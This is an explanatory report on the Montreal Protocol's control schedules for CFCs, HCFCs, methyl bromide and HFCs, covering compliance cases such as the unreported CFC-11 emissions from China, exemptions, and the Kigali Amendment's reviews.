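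The Copenhagen adjustments raised the question of whether developing countries should also move faster. In 1995 the parties decided that developing countries covered by Article 5 could delay the measures adopted in London by ten years, which made their deadline for CFCs and halons 2010, as the University of Oregon's copy of the adjustment shows. According to India Environment Portal's account, the Copenhagen meeting brought forward these countries' complete halt in CFC use to the end of 2005, but the treaty text does not support this date.

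An Article 5 party with a baseline of 100 units of CFCs could consume 100 a year through 2004, 50 a year in 2005 and 2006, 15 a year from 2007 to 2009, and nothing from 2010. It could consume at most 645 units from 2000 to 2010, the same total the London schedule would have allowed an industrialised country with that baseline a decade earlier. Because industrialised countries had since moved to the Copenhagen dates, the gap between the two groups' CFC phase-out dates grew from ten years to fourteen.

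Factories in industrialised countries that made CFCs for developing countries also had to wind down. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits this production to 80 per cent of its 1995 to 1997 average from 2003, 50 per cent from 2005, 15 per cent from 2007, and zero from 2010. From that year, no party could make CFCs for ordinary use.

### What happens when a country breaks the limits

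The 1987 text set no penalties. Its Article 8 only required the parties, at their first meeting, to approve a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. They adopted an interim version in London in 1990 and the permanent one in Copenhagen in 1992.

A party can start a case by sending the Secretariat evidence about another party, which then normally has three months to reply. The Secretariat can also raise a problem it finds in a country's data, or a party can report that it is unable to comply despite its best efforts. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties elected with regard to geographical balance, which looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations. Members involved in a case cannot help write the recommendations on it. The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision, and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of a country's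 rights under the treaty.

The procedure soon faced its first serious test, when Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop making and using CFCs by 1996. The parties recommended international assistance but tied it to regular reporting, and they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late, after foreign donors helped pay for their closure. Russia stayed in the treaty and eventually did what it required. A penalty alone would probably not have achieved this, given the state of the Russian economy at the time.

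Russia had reported its own problem, which made the case fairly easy to start. The procedure is much weaker when nobody reports one. Each party sends the Secretariat annual figures on its production, imports and exports, and the committee mostly compares these with the limits. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. If a factory makes CFCs secretly and the government does not know about it or does not report it, the country's figures will still appear to comply.

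### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 is one of the five original CFCs, and manufacturers used it mainly to make insulating foam. By 2010 its production should have been close to zero. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have declined gradually.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature* in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or a quarter. In their models, changes in how air moves through the stratosphere could explain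 up to half of this rise. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

The measurements came from remote stations, which are good at detecting a change in the world total but poor at locating it. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations much closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Their paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more, plus or minus 3,000, in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

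This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase elsewhere, but they could check only regions with suitable stations nearby. Large parts of the world had none, so some of the extra CFC-11 may have come from there.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they were using CFC-11, partly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. In November the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and asked one another for relevant information. They did not formally find China in non-compliance.

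They arguably had grounds to do so. The protocol requires each party to "ensure" that production stays within the limit, so illegal factories count against a country whether or not its government approved of them. But Rigby and colleagues had measured emissions, while the treaty limits production and consumption. Foam made with CFC-11 can release the gas years later, so the parties could not tell from one year's emissions how much a country had produced that year. China was also cooperating, and a formal case would have required other governments to accuse it.

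Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues estimated that the world emitted about 18,000 tonnes less in 2019 than in 2018, returning emissions to roughly their level before the rise. In a companion paper the same year, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 10,000 tonnes a year below their 2014 to 2017 level.

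The public exposure probably deserves much of the credit for this, but some factories may have stopped before the first paper came out. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, and inferred that production was declining during 2017 and 2018. They also estimated that eastern China's foams and other products could contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, much of which will eventually leak.

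The case worked out fairly well because scientists had measurements that did not depend on the country under suspicion. Governments pay for most of the stations, but no single government controls the whole network, and CFC-11 from one country soon mixes into air that others can sample. But scientists did not publish evidence of the rise until about five years after it began, and they took another year to find where much of it came from.

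Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the parties discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, along with liability and data sharing. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed that the subject was important but not on issues such as operating arrangements for host countries, and they adopted no decision. A government may reasonably hesitate to host a station whose measurements could show that it, or its neighbour, has broken the treaty.

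### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Although 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out, their levels in the air have fallen more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The two figures differ mostly because the chemicals last a long time, which is why the total in the worked example matters more than the final deadline.

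If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, and the 2026 edition may revise them.

The large Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 followed a small one in 2025, which WMO (2026) ranks as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The Ozone Secretariat notes that even in 2026 ozone concentrations were higher than in the most depleted years of the early 2000s, which fits a gradual recovery better than the hole's area does.

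The 99.5 per cent figure also leaves out the important use of chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. The protocol's current definition of production excludes any chemical that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock, but the 1987 definition did not. Reimann et al. (2026) explain that the protocol's technical panel once estimated emissions from well-run feedstock plants at about 0.5 per cent of production, and projected that total feedstock emissions would fall between the mid-1990s and 2000. The projection seemed sensible at the time because carbon tetrachloride was a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which the parties were about to phase out.

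Feedstock use, by contrast, has increased since 1987, and the resulting emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to research reported in Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. Luke Western, one of the researchers, told the magazine that these sources are becoming relevant because the treaty has been so successful, and that much larger emissions obscured them a few decades ago.

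## HCFCs and methyl bromide: an acceleration, a set of exemptions and a loosening

CFCs were in some ways an easy case, because manufacturers could replace them with HCFCs in many uses. The parties then had to phase out HCFCs too, although many companies had only recently switched to them. Farmers who relied on the fumigant methyl bromide argued that no alternative they could afford worked as well. The parties brought forward the deadlines for phasing out both chemicals, but they also exempted thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide, and in 2018 they used an adjustment to widen the permitted uses of HCFCs.

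### HCFCs as a stopgap

The protocol gives HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, about a twentieth that of CFC-11. According to the EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, HCFCs came into use as replacements for CFCs in air conditioning, foams and some refrigeration equipment. Without them, companies would probably have kept using CFCs longer.

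The parties added HCFCs to the protocol by amendment in 1992. Under the formula in the EPA's *HCFC Phaseout Schedule*, an industrialised country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The CFC part left room for HCFC use to grow as companies switched from CFCs. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1989 could add 2.8 weighted tonnes of HCFCs to its cap, or about 51 actual tonnes of HCFC-22.

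In 1995 the parties lowered the figure from its original 3.1 per cent, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. In the same adjustment they set HCFC limits for developing countries, which had to freeze consumption in 2016 at whatever level they reached in 2015 and end it in 2040. This gave governments little reason to limit consumption before 2015. By about 2001, HCFC production and consumption in China and India were following the path that CFCs had taken there, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007).

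### The 2007 acceleration

In September 2007 the parties replaced most of this schedule. The table compares the old limits with those in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007). Percentages are shares of each country's baseline. For developing countries, the baseline became their average for 2009 and 2010.

| | Before the 2007 adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrialised countries** | | |
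| Consumption from 2010 | 35% | 25% |
| Consumption from 2015 | 10% | 10% |
| Consumption from 2020 | 0.5%, for servicing only | Zero, except 0.5% for servicing |
| Consumption from 2030 | Zero | Zero |
| Production | Frozen from 2004 | Same cuts as consumption |
| **Developing countries** | | |
| Freeze | 2016, at the 2015 level | 2013, at the 2009–2010 average |
| Consumption from 2015 | No cut | 90% |
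| Consumption from 2020 | No cut | 65% |
| Consumption from 2025 | No cut | 32.5% |
| Consumption from 2030 | No cut | Zero, except an average of 2.5% for servicing |
| Consumption from 2040 | Zero | Zero |
| Production | Frozen from 2016 | Same cuts as consumption |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described this as bringing the phase-out forward by a decade, from 2030 to 2020 for industrialised countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones. For consumption in industrialised countries, though, the new date changed little. They already had to cut to 0.5 per cent of their baseline in 2020 and use that remainder only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, and the new text gives them the same allowance until 2030. For them, only the 2010 step became stricter. An industrialised country with a baseline of 100 units could have consumed 230 units from 2010 to 2029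 under the old limits and 180 under the new ones, or 22 per cent less. The European Union had already decided to go further, and EFCTC, an industry group, pointed out that EU law would ban the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010 anyway.

The adjustment made much more difference in developing countries. If a country's consumption had stayed at 100 units a year, the old rules would have allowed it 2,400 units from 2016 to 2039. The new rules allow 872.5, a reduction of 64 per cent. The actual difference is probably larger, because consumption was growing and the old freeze would have set a higher limit.

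In 2007 the parties chose 2009 and 2010 as the new baseline years, so a government could still increase its later allowance by consuming more in those two years. The United States had suggested 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. The parties settled on the later baseline in return for deeper cuts.

### The bargain behind it

Developing countries had strongly opposed an earlier phase-out when governments first raised the idea about six years before. In 2007 China, the largest HCFC producer and the main opponent, was more flexible than some delegates expected, and it obtained commitments on funding and access to alternatives.

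The parties set out those commitments in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*. They agreed that the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' extra costs, would have "stable and sufficient" money to cover all agreed costs of the faster schedule. They also told the fund to change its rules on factories built after 1995 and on "second conversions" by companies that had already switched chemicals once, typically from CFCs to HCFCs. Brazil and Argentina had wanted a legal link between the money and the limits. The funding promise is in the decision that accompanied the adjustment, not in the adjusted treaty text, so a funding shortfall would not automatically suspend the limits.

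Developing countries had another financial reason to agree. Some delegates feared that donors would stop replenishing the fund, or merge it into another one, if it had nothing left to finance once CFCs were gone. New obligations would help keep the fund going. Russia, which could not draw on the fund, said the schedule would be difficult but did not actively oppose it.

Industrialised countries supported a faster phase-out mainly for its climate benefit, because HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The United States argued that it would do more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries. Some observers suspected that the US government also wanted to draw attention away from the UN climate talks. This may be true, but the cuts would reduce warming whatever the motive.

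The early steps also helped, because without the 10 per cent cut in 2015 and the 35 per cent cut in 2020, developing countries would not have faced their first cut until 2025. The parties also asked the fund to give priority to phasing out the HCFCs that damage ozone most, and to substitutes with less effect on the climate.

Estimates at the time put the benefit at 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, up to five times the reductions expected from Kyoto's first commitment period. These figures depend heavily on what companies use instead of HCFCs. The protocol's technical experts warned in 2007 that the climate would benefit only if climate-friendly alternatives were developed early, and even the United States cautioned against assuming the maximum. Du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, reports that atmospheric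 levels of the most common HFCs rose by more than 140 per cent from 2011 to 2019, partly because HFCs were replacing HCFCs. The net climate gain was therefore probably well below the top of the range, at least until the parties began to limit HFCs as well.

The evidence on compliance is better. Du Toit finds that industrialised countries have almost completely phased out HCFCs apart from the remaining permitted uses. Developing countries had to meet their 67.5 per cent cut in 2025. By late August 2026, 103 of them had reported their 2025 figures, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Of these, only the Republic of the Congo and Equatorial Guinea had exceeded their HCFC limits. Both use very small amounts and had not yet explained the excess. More than forty developing countries had not yet reported.

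### Methyl bromide: three adjustments and a deadline

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill fungi, weeds, insects and worms. They cover the ground with plastic sheets, but 50 to 95 per cent of the gas still escapes into the air, according to the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Millers and shippers also use it to fumigate buildings and goods. Alternatives such as steam treatment and other pesticides do not suit every soil, pest or crop.

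The parties first limited methyl bromide in 1992, when they agreed to freeze industrialised countries' use at its 1991 level from 1995. In the 1995 adjustment they added cuts to 75 per cent of that level in 2001, 50 per cent in 2005 and zero in 2010. In 1997 they brought these cuts forward, as the table shows for an industrialised country that used 100 units in 1991.

| Period | Yearly limit under the 1995 adjustment | Yearly limit under the 1997 adjustment |
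|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 100 | 75 |
| 2001–2002 | 75 | 50 |
| 2003–2004 | 75 | 30 |
| 2005–2009 | 50 | 0 |
| From 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, 1999–2009** | **750** | **310** |

On paper, the 1997 adjustment removed 59 per cent of what a country could have used over those eleven years. In 1995, developing countries had agreed only to freeze their use in 2002 at the average for 1995 to 1998. The adjustment also required them to cut it by 20 per cent in 2005 and end it in 2015.

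The 1999 adjustment kept these dates but limited how much methyl bromide factories in industrialised countries could make for developing ones. From 2005 they could make no more than 80 per cent of their 1995 to 1998 average for this purpose, and from 2015 they could make none.

The parties included an exemption in the schedule from the start. In 1995 they reserved the right to allow "critical agricultural uses" after the final date, and asked for an assessment of whether such an exemption was needed and what its criteria should be. In 1997, as they brought the date forward, they dropped the word "agricultural", which opened the exemption to flour mills and food stores as well as farms. The wider exemption perhaps made the earlier deadline easier to accept.

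### How critical-use exemptions work

According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use counts as critical if losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption" and users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, says that when the parties agreed the rule, environmental groups warned that including economic difficulties would increase the use of methyl bromide in soil.

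In the United States, growers and other users apply to the EPA, and the government decides which uses to nominate. The protocol's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of experts under the technology and economics panel, then reviews each nomination. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. The Meeting of the Parties decides, and the EPA then issues a rule that permits the production. The whole process can take three years.

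The parties do not always follow the expert committee's advice. In 2006, every government that challenged a recommendation received more than the committee had advised for some uses. A year later, the parties granted the largest users less than the committee had recommended, and gave the United States 20 per cent less than it had asked for.

The parties failed to agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to call an extraordinary one, the first in the protocol's history. In March 2004 they settled on a "double cap", which limited both a country's total critical use and how much of it could come from new production. For 2005, new production could be up to 30 per cent of the 1991 level, and any further critical use had to come from stocks.

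The United States received the full 30 per cent, the same as the limit for 2003 and 2004, so the first year of the phase-out required no cut in its new supply. Its 7,659 tonnes of permitted new production were almost twice the 3,910 tonnes that the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005* lists for the whole European Community. Tomatoes, strawberries, peppers and the crop group that includes melons and cucumbers made up nearly four-fifths of the American uses on the list, which also included less than a tonne for smokehouse ham.

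The parties later raised the US total for 2005 to about 9,500 tonnes, including stocks. The world totals in the table come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the US percentages of baseline come from the EPA. The last column is an estimate based on both sources, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent.

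| Year | Exempted worldwide (tonnes) | US exemption as a share of its 1991 level | US share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 16,050 | 37% | 60% |
| 2006 | About 13,400 | 32% | 60% |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 26% | 70% |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 21% | 75% |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 16.7% | 80% |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 12.7% | 90% |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 8.1% | 90% |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 2013 | 611 | 2.2% | 90% |

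Exemptions fell every year, but they took eight years after the deadline to drop below 1,000 tonnes. The US share grew because other countries gave up methyl bromide sooner. The total then rose from 484 tonnes in 2014 to 745 in 2015, when developing countries reached their own deadline and began to need exemptions. It was 658 tonnes in 2016, 290 in 2017, 244 in 2018 and about 44 in 2022.

By 2025 the only exemption left allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for young strawberry plants. It may be the last, because Canada's pesticide regulator has cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

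This decline happened mostly because governments asked for less. From 2005 to 2013 the parties granted between 80 and 88 per cent of what governments requested each year. Some governments probably kept their requests down because they expected scrutiny, so the annual review may have had more effect than these percentages suggest.

Exemptions are also an imperfect measure of use, since farmers could draw on old stocks. The United States held about 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than its exemption for the following year. This supports the Natural Resources Defense Council's argument, in the lawsuit over the EPA's rule, that the country needed less new production. By the end of 2014 only 158 tonnes remained. The technology panel cautions that where such stocks exist, a fall in exemptions does not show that users have adopted alternatives. It thinks developing countries may still hold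 about 1,000 tonnes that nobody has to report.

### Quarantine and pre-shipment uses

Methyl bromide used for quarantine or pre-shipment treatment does not count towards a country's limit. Quarantine treatment keeps specific pests out of a region, for example by killing beetles in imported logs. Pre-shipment treatment of cargo, such as nuts, takes place within 21 days before export to meet official requirements. Governments need no nomination or vote for these uses, and the protocol sets no date for ending them.

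In 2024, 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes this way, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is roughly 2,000 times the critical-use exemptions for the same year. Countries have good reason to want the exclusion, because foreign pests can do lasting damage to farms and forests, and importing countries often require the treatment. But without a limit or yearly review, users have less reason to switch to alternatives.

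Whether methyl bromide counts towards a country's limit depends on how the government classifies its use. Sri Lanka first reported 34 tonnes for 2024, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, against a limit of zero. It then confirmed that all of it had been for quarantine and pre-shipment, and its official consumption became zero. The correction may well be right, but the same amount of gas reaches the atmosphere under either classification.

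### The 2018 Quito adjustment

In November 2018, just over a year before industrialised countries had to phase out HCFC consumption, the parties met in Quito and expanded the uses allowed after the phase-out. The 2007 text let these countries keep consuming 0.5 per cent, but only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed in 2020. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* adds the servicing of existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. Developing countries may use their allowance after 2030 for the same purposes.

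The percentages did not change. An industrialised country with a baseline of 100 units could still consume only half a unit a year. But the parties gave themselves the power to permit "essential" uses of HCFCs beyond these allowances, with no numerical ceiling. So the adjustment loosened the treaty, though the immediate effect was small. In a separate decision at the same meeting, the parties added HCFCs to the general exemption for laboratory work.

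The reasons for the change were mostly technical. In 2007 the parties had agreed to consider by 2015 whether industrialised countries would need essential-use exemptions, and to review the servicing allowance that year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* cites a 2018 report by the technology panel, which found a continuing need for HCFCs in laboratories, fire protection and a few other niche uses. A review can therefore give parties reason to loosen a limit as well as to tighten it.

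Politics also shaped the exemptions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), the United States made one proposal, Australia and Canada made another, and Russia then asked the parties to include rocket solvents and medical sprays. Nigeria warned that these exceptions could open a "floodgate" of further requests. Some developing countries did ask for more, wanting countries with very hot climates to be able to keep using HCFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning beyond 2025. Others called this a "blank check", and the parties agreed only to examine the question.

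Nigeria's fear has not come true so far, at least through this procedure, because the parties have adopted no further adjustment. But the Quito adjustment shows that they can use Article 2(9) to relax a limit as well as tighten it. They followed the same procedure as in 2007, and the change took effect on 21 June 2019 without ratification. The main legal difference is that a tighter limit obliges every party to act, whereas a looser one only gives permission, so any party may keep stricter rules at home.

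### Why the tightening stopped in 2007

The Ozone Secretariat lists no adjustments between 2007 and 2018, so the HCFC acceleration is the last adjustment to tighten a schedule. The simplest explanation is that little was left to tighten. By 2007 the parties had eliminated almost 95 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride were due to reach zero everywhere by 2010, and methyl bromide and the solvent methyl chloroform by 2015, apart from exemptions. In 2018 the scientific panel said that few new options remained for speeding up the ozone layer's recovery, so compliance was key.

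A general loss of will fits the evidence less well. The parties spent much of this period negotiating limits on HFCs and adopted them in 2016, even though this required an amendment, the slower and more difficult procedure. Governments that had lost interest in stricter rules are unlikely to have done this.

But they were less willing to act on particular chemicals. In 2005 they put off a European proposal to adjust the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries. In 2007 Kenya planned to propose an adjustment the following year to reduce unwanted supplies of the fumigant, but no adjustment followed. There was also still some room to act on HCFCs. At the Quito meeting, the International Institute of Refrigeration urged governments to phase them out immediately and suggested changing the schedule to start where climate-friendly substitutes were easiest to introduce.

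The largest remaining opportunities were probably in uses that the schedules do not cover. Factories used about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock in 2024, and an earlier phase-out date would not affect that use or quarantine fumigation. The parties could probably restrict the quarantine exclusion by adjustment, since they restated it in their 1995 adjustment. A lack of will is the better explanation for why they have left it in place for three decades.

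## HFCs: the Kigali Amendment's fixed steps and scheduled reviews

HFCs were not on the Montreal Protocol's lists of controlled substances, so the parties had to amend the treaty to limit them. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) write in *10 Years After Kigali* that their organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was among the first to propose such an amendment, in 2008. Detailed negotiations took seven years. They ended in October 2016 after an all-night session in Kigali, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

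By then HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because companies needed replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. Over seven years, growth of 10 per cent a year nearly doubles consumption, and growth of 15 per cent multiplies it by more than two and a half.

The amendment procedure was only one cause of the delay. Before ratification could start, governments had to agree on a text, which meant settling who would cut first and who would pay. They would have had to settle the same questions for an adjustment. Governments also had to accept that an ozone treaty could control chemicals that do not deplete ozone. The legal justification was that the Vienna Convention on ozone requires its parties to protect health and the environment, and covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

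### Four timetables

The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out four timetables, two for industrialised countries and two for developing ones. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* names the countries with special terms. The industrialised countries with special terms are Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The developing countries with special terms are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies. China is in the main group of developing countries.

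| | Most industrialised countries | Russia's group | Most developing countries | India's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC consumption in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second limit | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
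| Third limit | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth limit | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The same percentages apply to production. No group has to reach zero, which is why officials call this a phase-down rather than a phase-out. The limits are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each chemical by its warming effect. A tonne of HFC-125 counts as 3,500 tonnes and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a company can stay within the same allowance by switching to an HFC that causes less warming.

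Suppose a country in the main developing group had average HFC consumption of 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in 2020 to 2022, and an HCFC baseline of 40 million tonnes in the same unit. Its HFC baseline would be 60 plus 65 per cent of 40, or 86 million tonnes.

| Period | Limit | Yearly allowance (million tonnes) | Compared with actual use in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 86.0 | 43% higher |
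| 2029–2034 | 90% | 77.4 | 29% higher |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 60.2 | About the same |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 43.0 | 28% lower |
| From 2045 | 20% | 17.2 | 71% lower |

This country would not have to cut its HFC use below its early-2020s level until 2040. Most of this room comes from the HCFC part of the baseline, which is included because developing countries must give up nearly all HCFCs by 2030 and some of their companies will switch to HFCs.

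The limits could still restrict a growing market early on. If the country's use had kept rising by 10 per cent a year from 60 million tonnes in 2021, it would have exceeded its allowance in 2025. The baseline years also included the pandemic, and in 2023 the parties made a separate decision about its effect on some countries' baselines.

India's group has looser terms than the main developing group. With a baseline of 100 units, one of its members could consume 1,660 units from 2028 to 2050, compared with 1,360 for a country in the main group. Most of the reduction comes in 2047, when the limit drops from 70 to 15 per cent of the baseline in a single step. The group's baseline years run to December 2026, so its members could still raise their future allowances by consuming more before then. The parties accepted the same risk in 2007, when they chose later baseline years for HCFCs.

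There is also an exemption for three types of air conditioner in 34 listed countries, where the average peak temperature exceeds 35 degrees Celsius for at least two months a year. The exemption lasts four years at first, and the parties can extend it where no suitable alternative exists.

### The states outside the amendment

The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, up from 169 a year earlier. The Ozone Secretariat calculates that those 175 represent over 92 per cent of the world's population. The count reached 176 in November.

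Easier terms were evidently not enough to persuade some countries to join, at least within ten years. The list of missing states published by allAfrica includes Iran, Iraq and Qatar from India's group, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan from Russia's.

Staying out has so far had little effect on these states' trade. Parties to the amendment must ban HFC trade with non-parties, but only from 2033. A government in no hurry to limit HFCs can therefore keep importing them for another six years, though it risks losing its suppliers after that.

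Countries can also seek easier terms after they ratify. The amendment lets the parties assign a country to the softer industrialised timetable by an ordinary decision. In July 2026 Azerbaijan, which had recently ratified, asked to discuss those provisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). It presumably wanted the softer terms for itself. The two industrialised timetables have the same percentages from 2029, so the main lasting benefit would be a larger baseline.

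### Reviews that have not changed the limits

HFCs are now controlled substances, so the parties can use adjustments to tighten the limits for every state that has joined the amendment. The amendment makes this explicit for developing countries, whose later dates are "subject to any adjustments".

In 2016 the parties also asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to review alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that. This is a weaker commitment than the one on CFCs made in London in 1990, when the parties scheduled a review with the stated aim of bringing the cuts forward. The HFC reviews have no such aim, and the parties don't have to respond to what the panel reports about the available technology.

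The panel delivered its first review in September 2022. It examined whether alternatives were on the market, technically proven, environmentally sound, affordable, safe, and easy to service. The Ozone Secretariat then wrote in *Issues for discussion* (2022) that the parties "may wish" to consider the report and recommend a way forward, but no adjustment followed. The panel suggested aligning these reviews with its four-yearly assessments to avoid duplicating work.

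The parties also asked for a separate review that could only loosen the schedule. Four or five years before 2028, the panel was to examine the technology so that the parties could consider delaying the freeze for India's group by two years, to allow for fast growth in some sectors. Delegates discussed this delay in Montreal in July 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 July 2024* (2024). That autumn the parties noted that several of these countries could have considerable demand for cooling equipment. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10* only asks the panel for an update in its 2026 assessment and leaves the freeze in 2028.

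By November 2026, no review or proposal had tightened or loosened the HFC schedule. The Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing that October still gave the final limits agreed in 2016. Any proposal to change the schedule at the November meeting had to circulate by May, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not list one among the main issues at the July talks.

The next good opportunity to adjust the HFC schedule is in 2027, when the parties will consider the panels' latest assessments and the technology panel's second review of HFC alternatives is due. An adjustment adopted late that year would normally take effect in mid-2028, in time to change the cuts due in January 2029. One adopted a year later would probably take effect too late to change them, unless the parties chose an earlier effective date than usual.

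### Whether to speed up the schedule

Kaur and colleagues want governments to start thinking about how to strengthen the phase-down and speed up the move to climate-safe cooling. The Ozone Secretariat reports that without the amendment, HFC emissions would almost triple, from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The existing schedule should prevent a total of more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050, avoiding about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

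Earlier cuts would prevent more warming. Probably the best argument that they are feasible is that developing countries' HFC use started falling in 2023, although most of these countries only had to freeze it from 2024 and don't have to cut it until 2029. The Secretariat also finds that companies have been developing and adopting alternatives that cause less warming at a faster pace, especially in refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps.

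HFCs are harder to replace in some uses. Asthma inhalers need new propellants that meet strict safety standards, and some fire-suppression systems, such as those on aircraft, have no fully viable substitute. But the amendment already allows exemptions for such uses, so they are a weak reason to keep the whole schedule as it is.

The objection from hot and fast-growing countries is more serious. At the parties' 2025 meeting in Nairobi (MOP37), Saudi Arabia, India, Kuwait, Bahrain, Lebanon and Malaysia stressed the difficulty of phasing down HFCs, especially in hot climates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Demand for cooling is growing quickly in many developing countries, which must also finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030. India's group does not have final baselines yet, so its members can't know how much a tighter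 percentage would cost them. This is a good reason to leave their schedule unchanged for now, but it does not apply to industrialised countries or to China.

The parties have so far treated faster action as voluntary. At MOP37 they asked the technology panel to prepare funding scenarios in which varying numbers of developing countries that have not yet submitted national HFC plans choose to phase down HFCs ahead of their targets. One delegation also wanted the panel to cost a direct move to chemicals the protocol does not control, but the others dropped the idea after a long debate. Donors can use such scenarios to estimate what early action would cost, but the scenarios do not oblige anyone to take it. The panel's main estimates, published in May 2026, assumed that countries would meet the existing targets.

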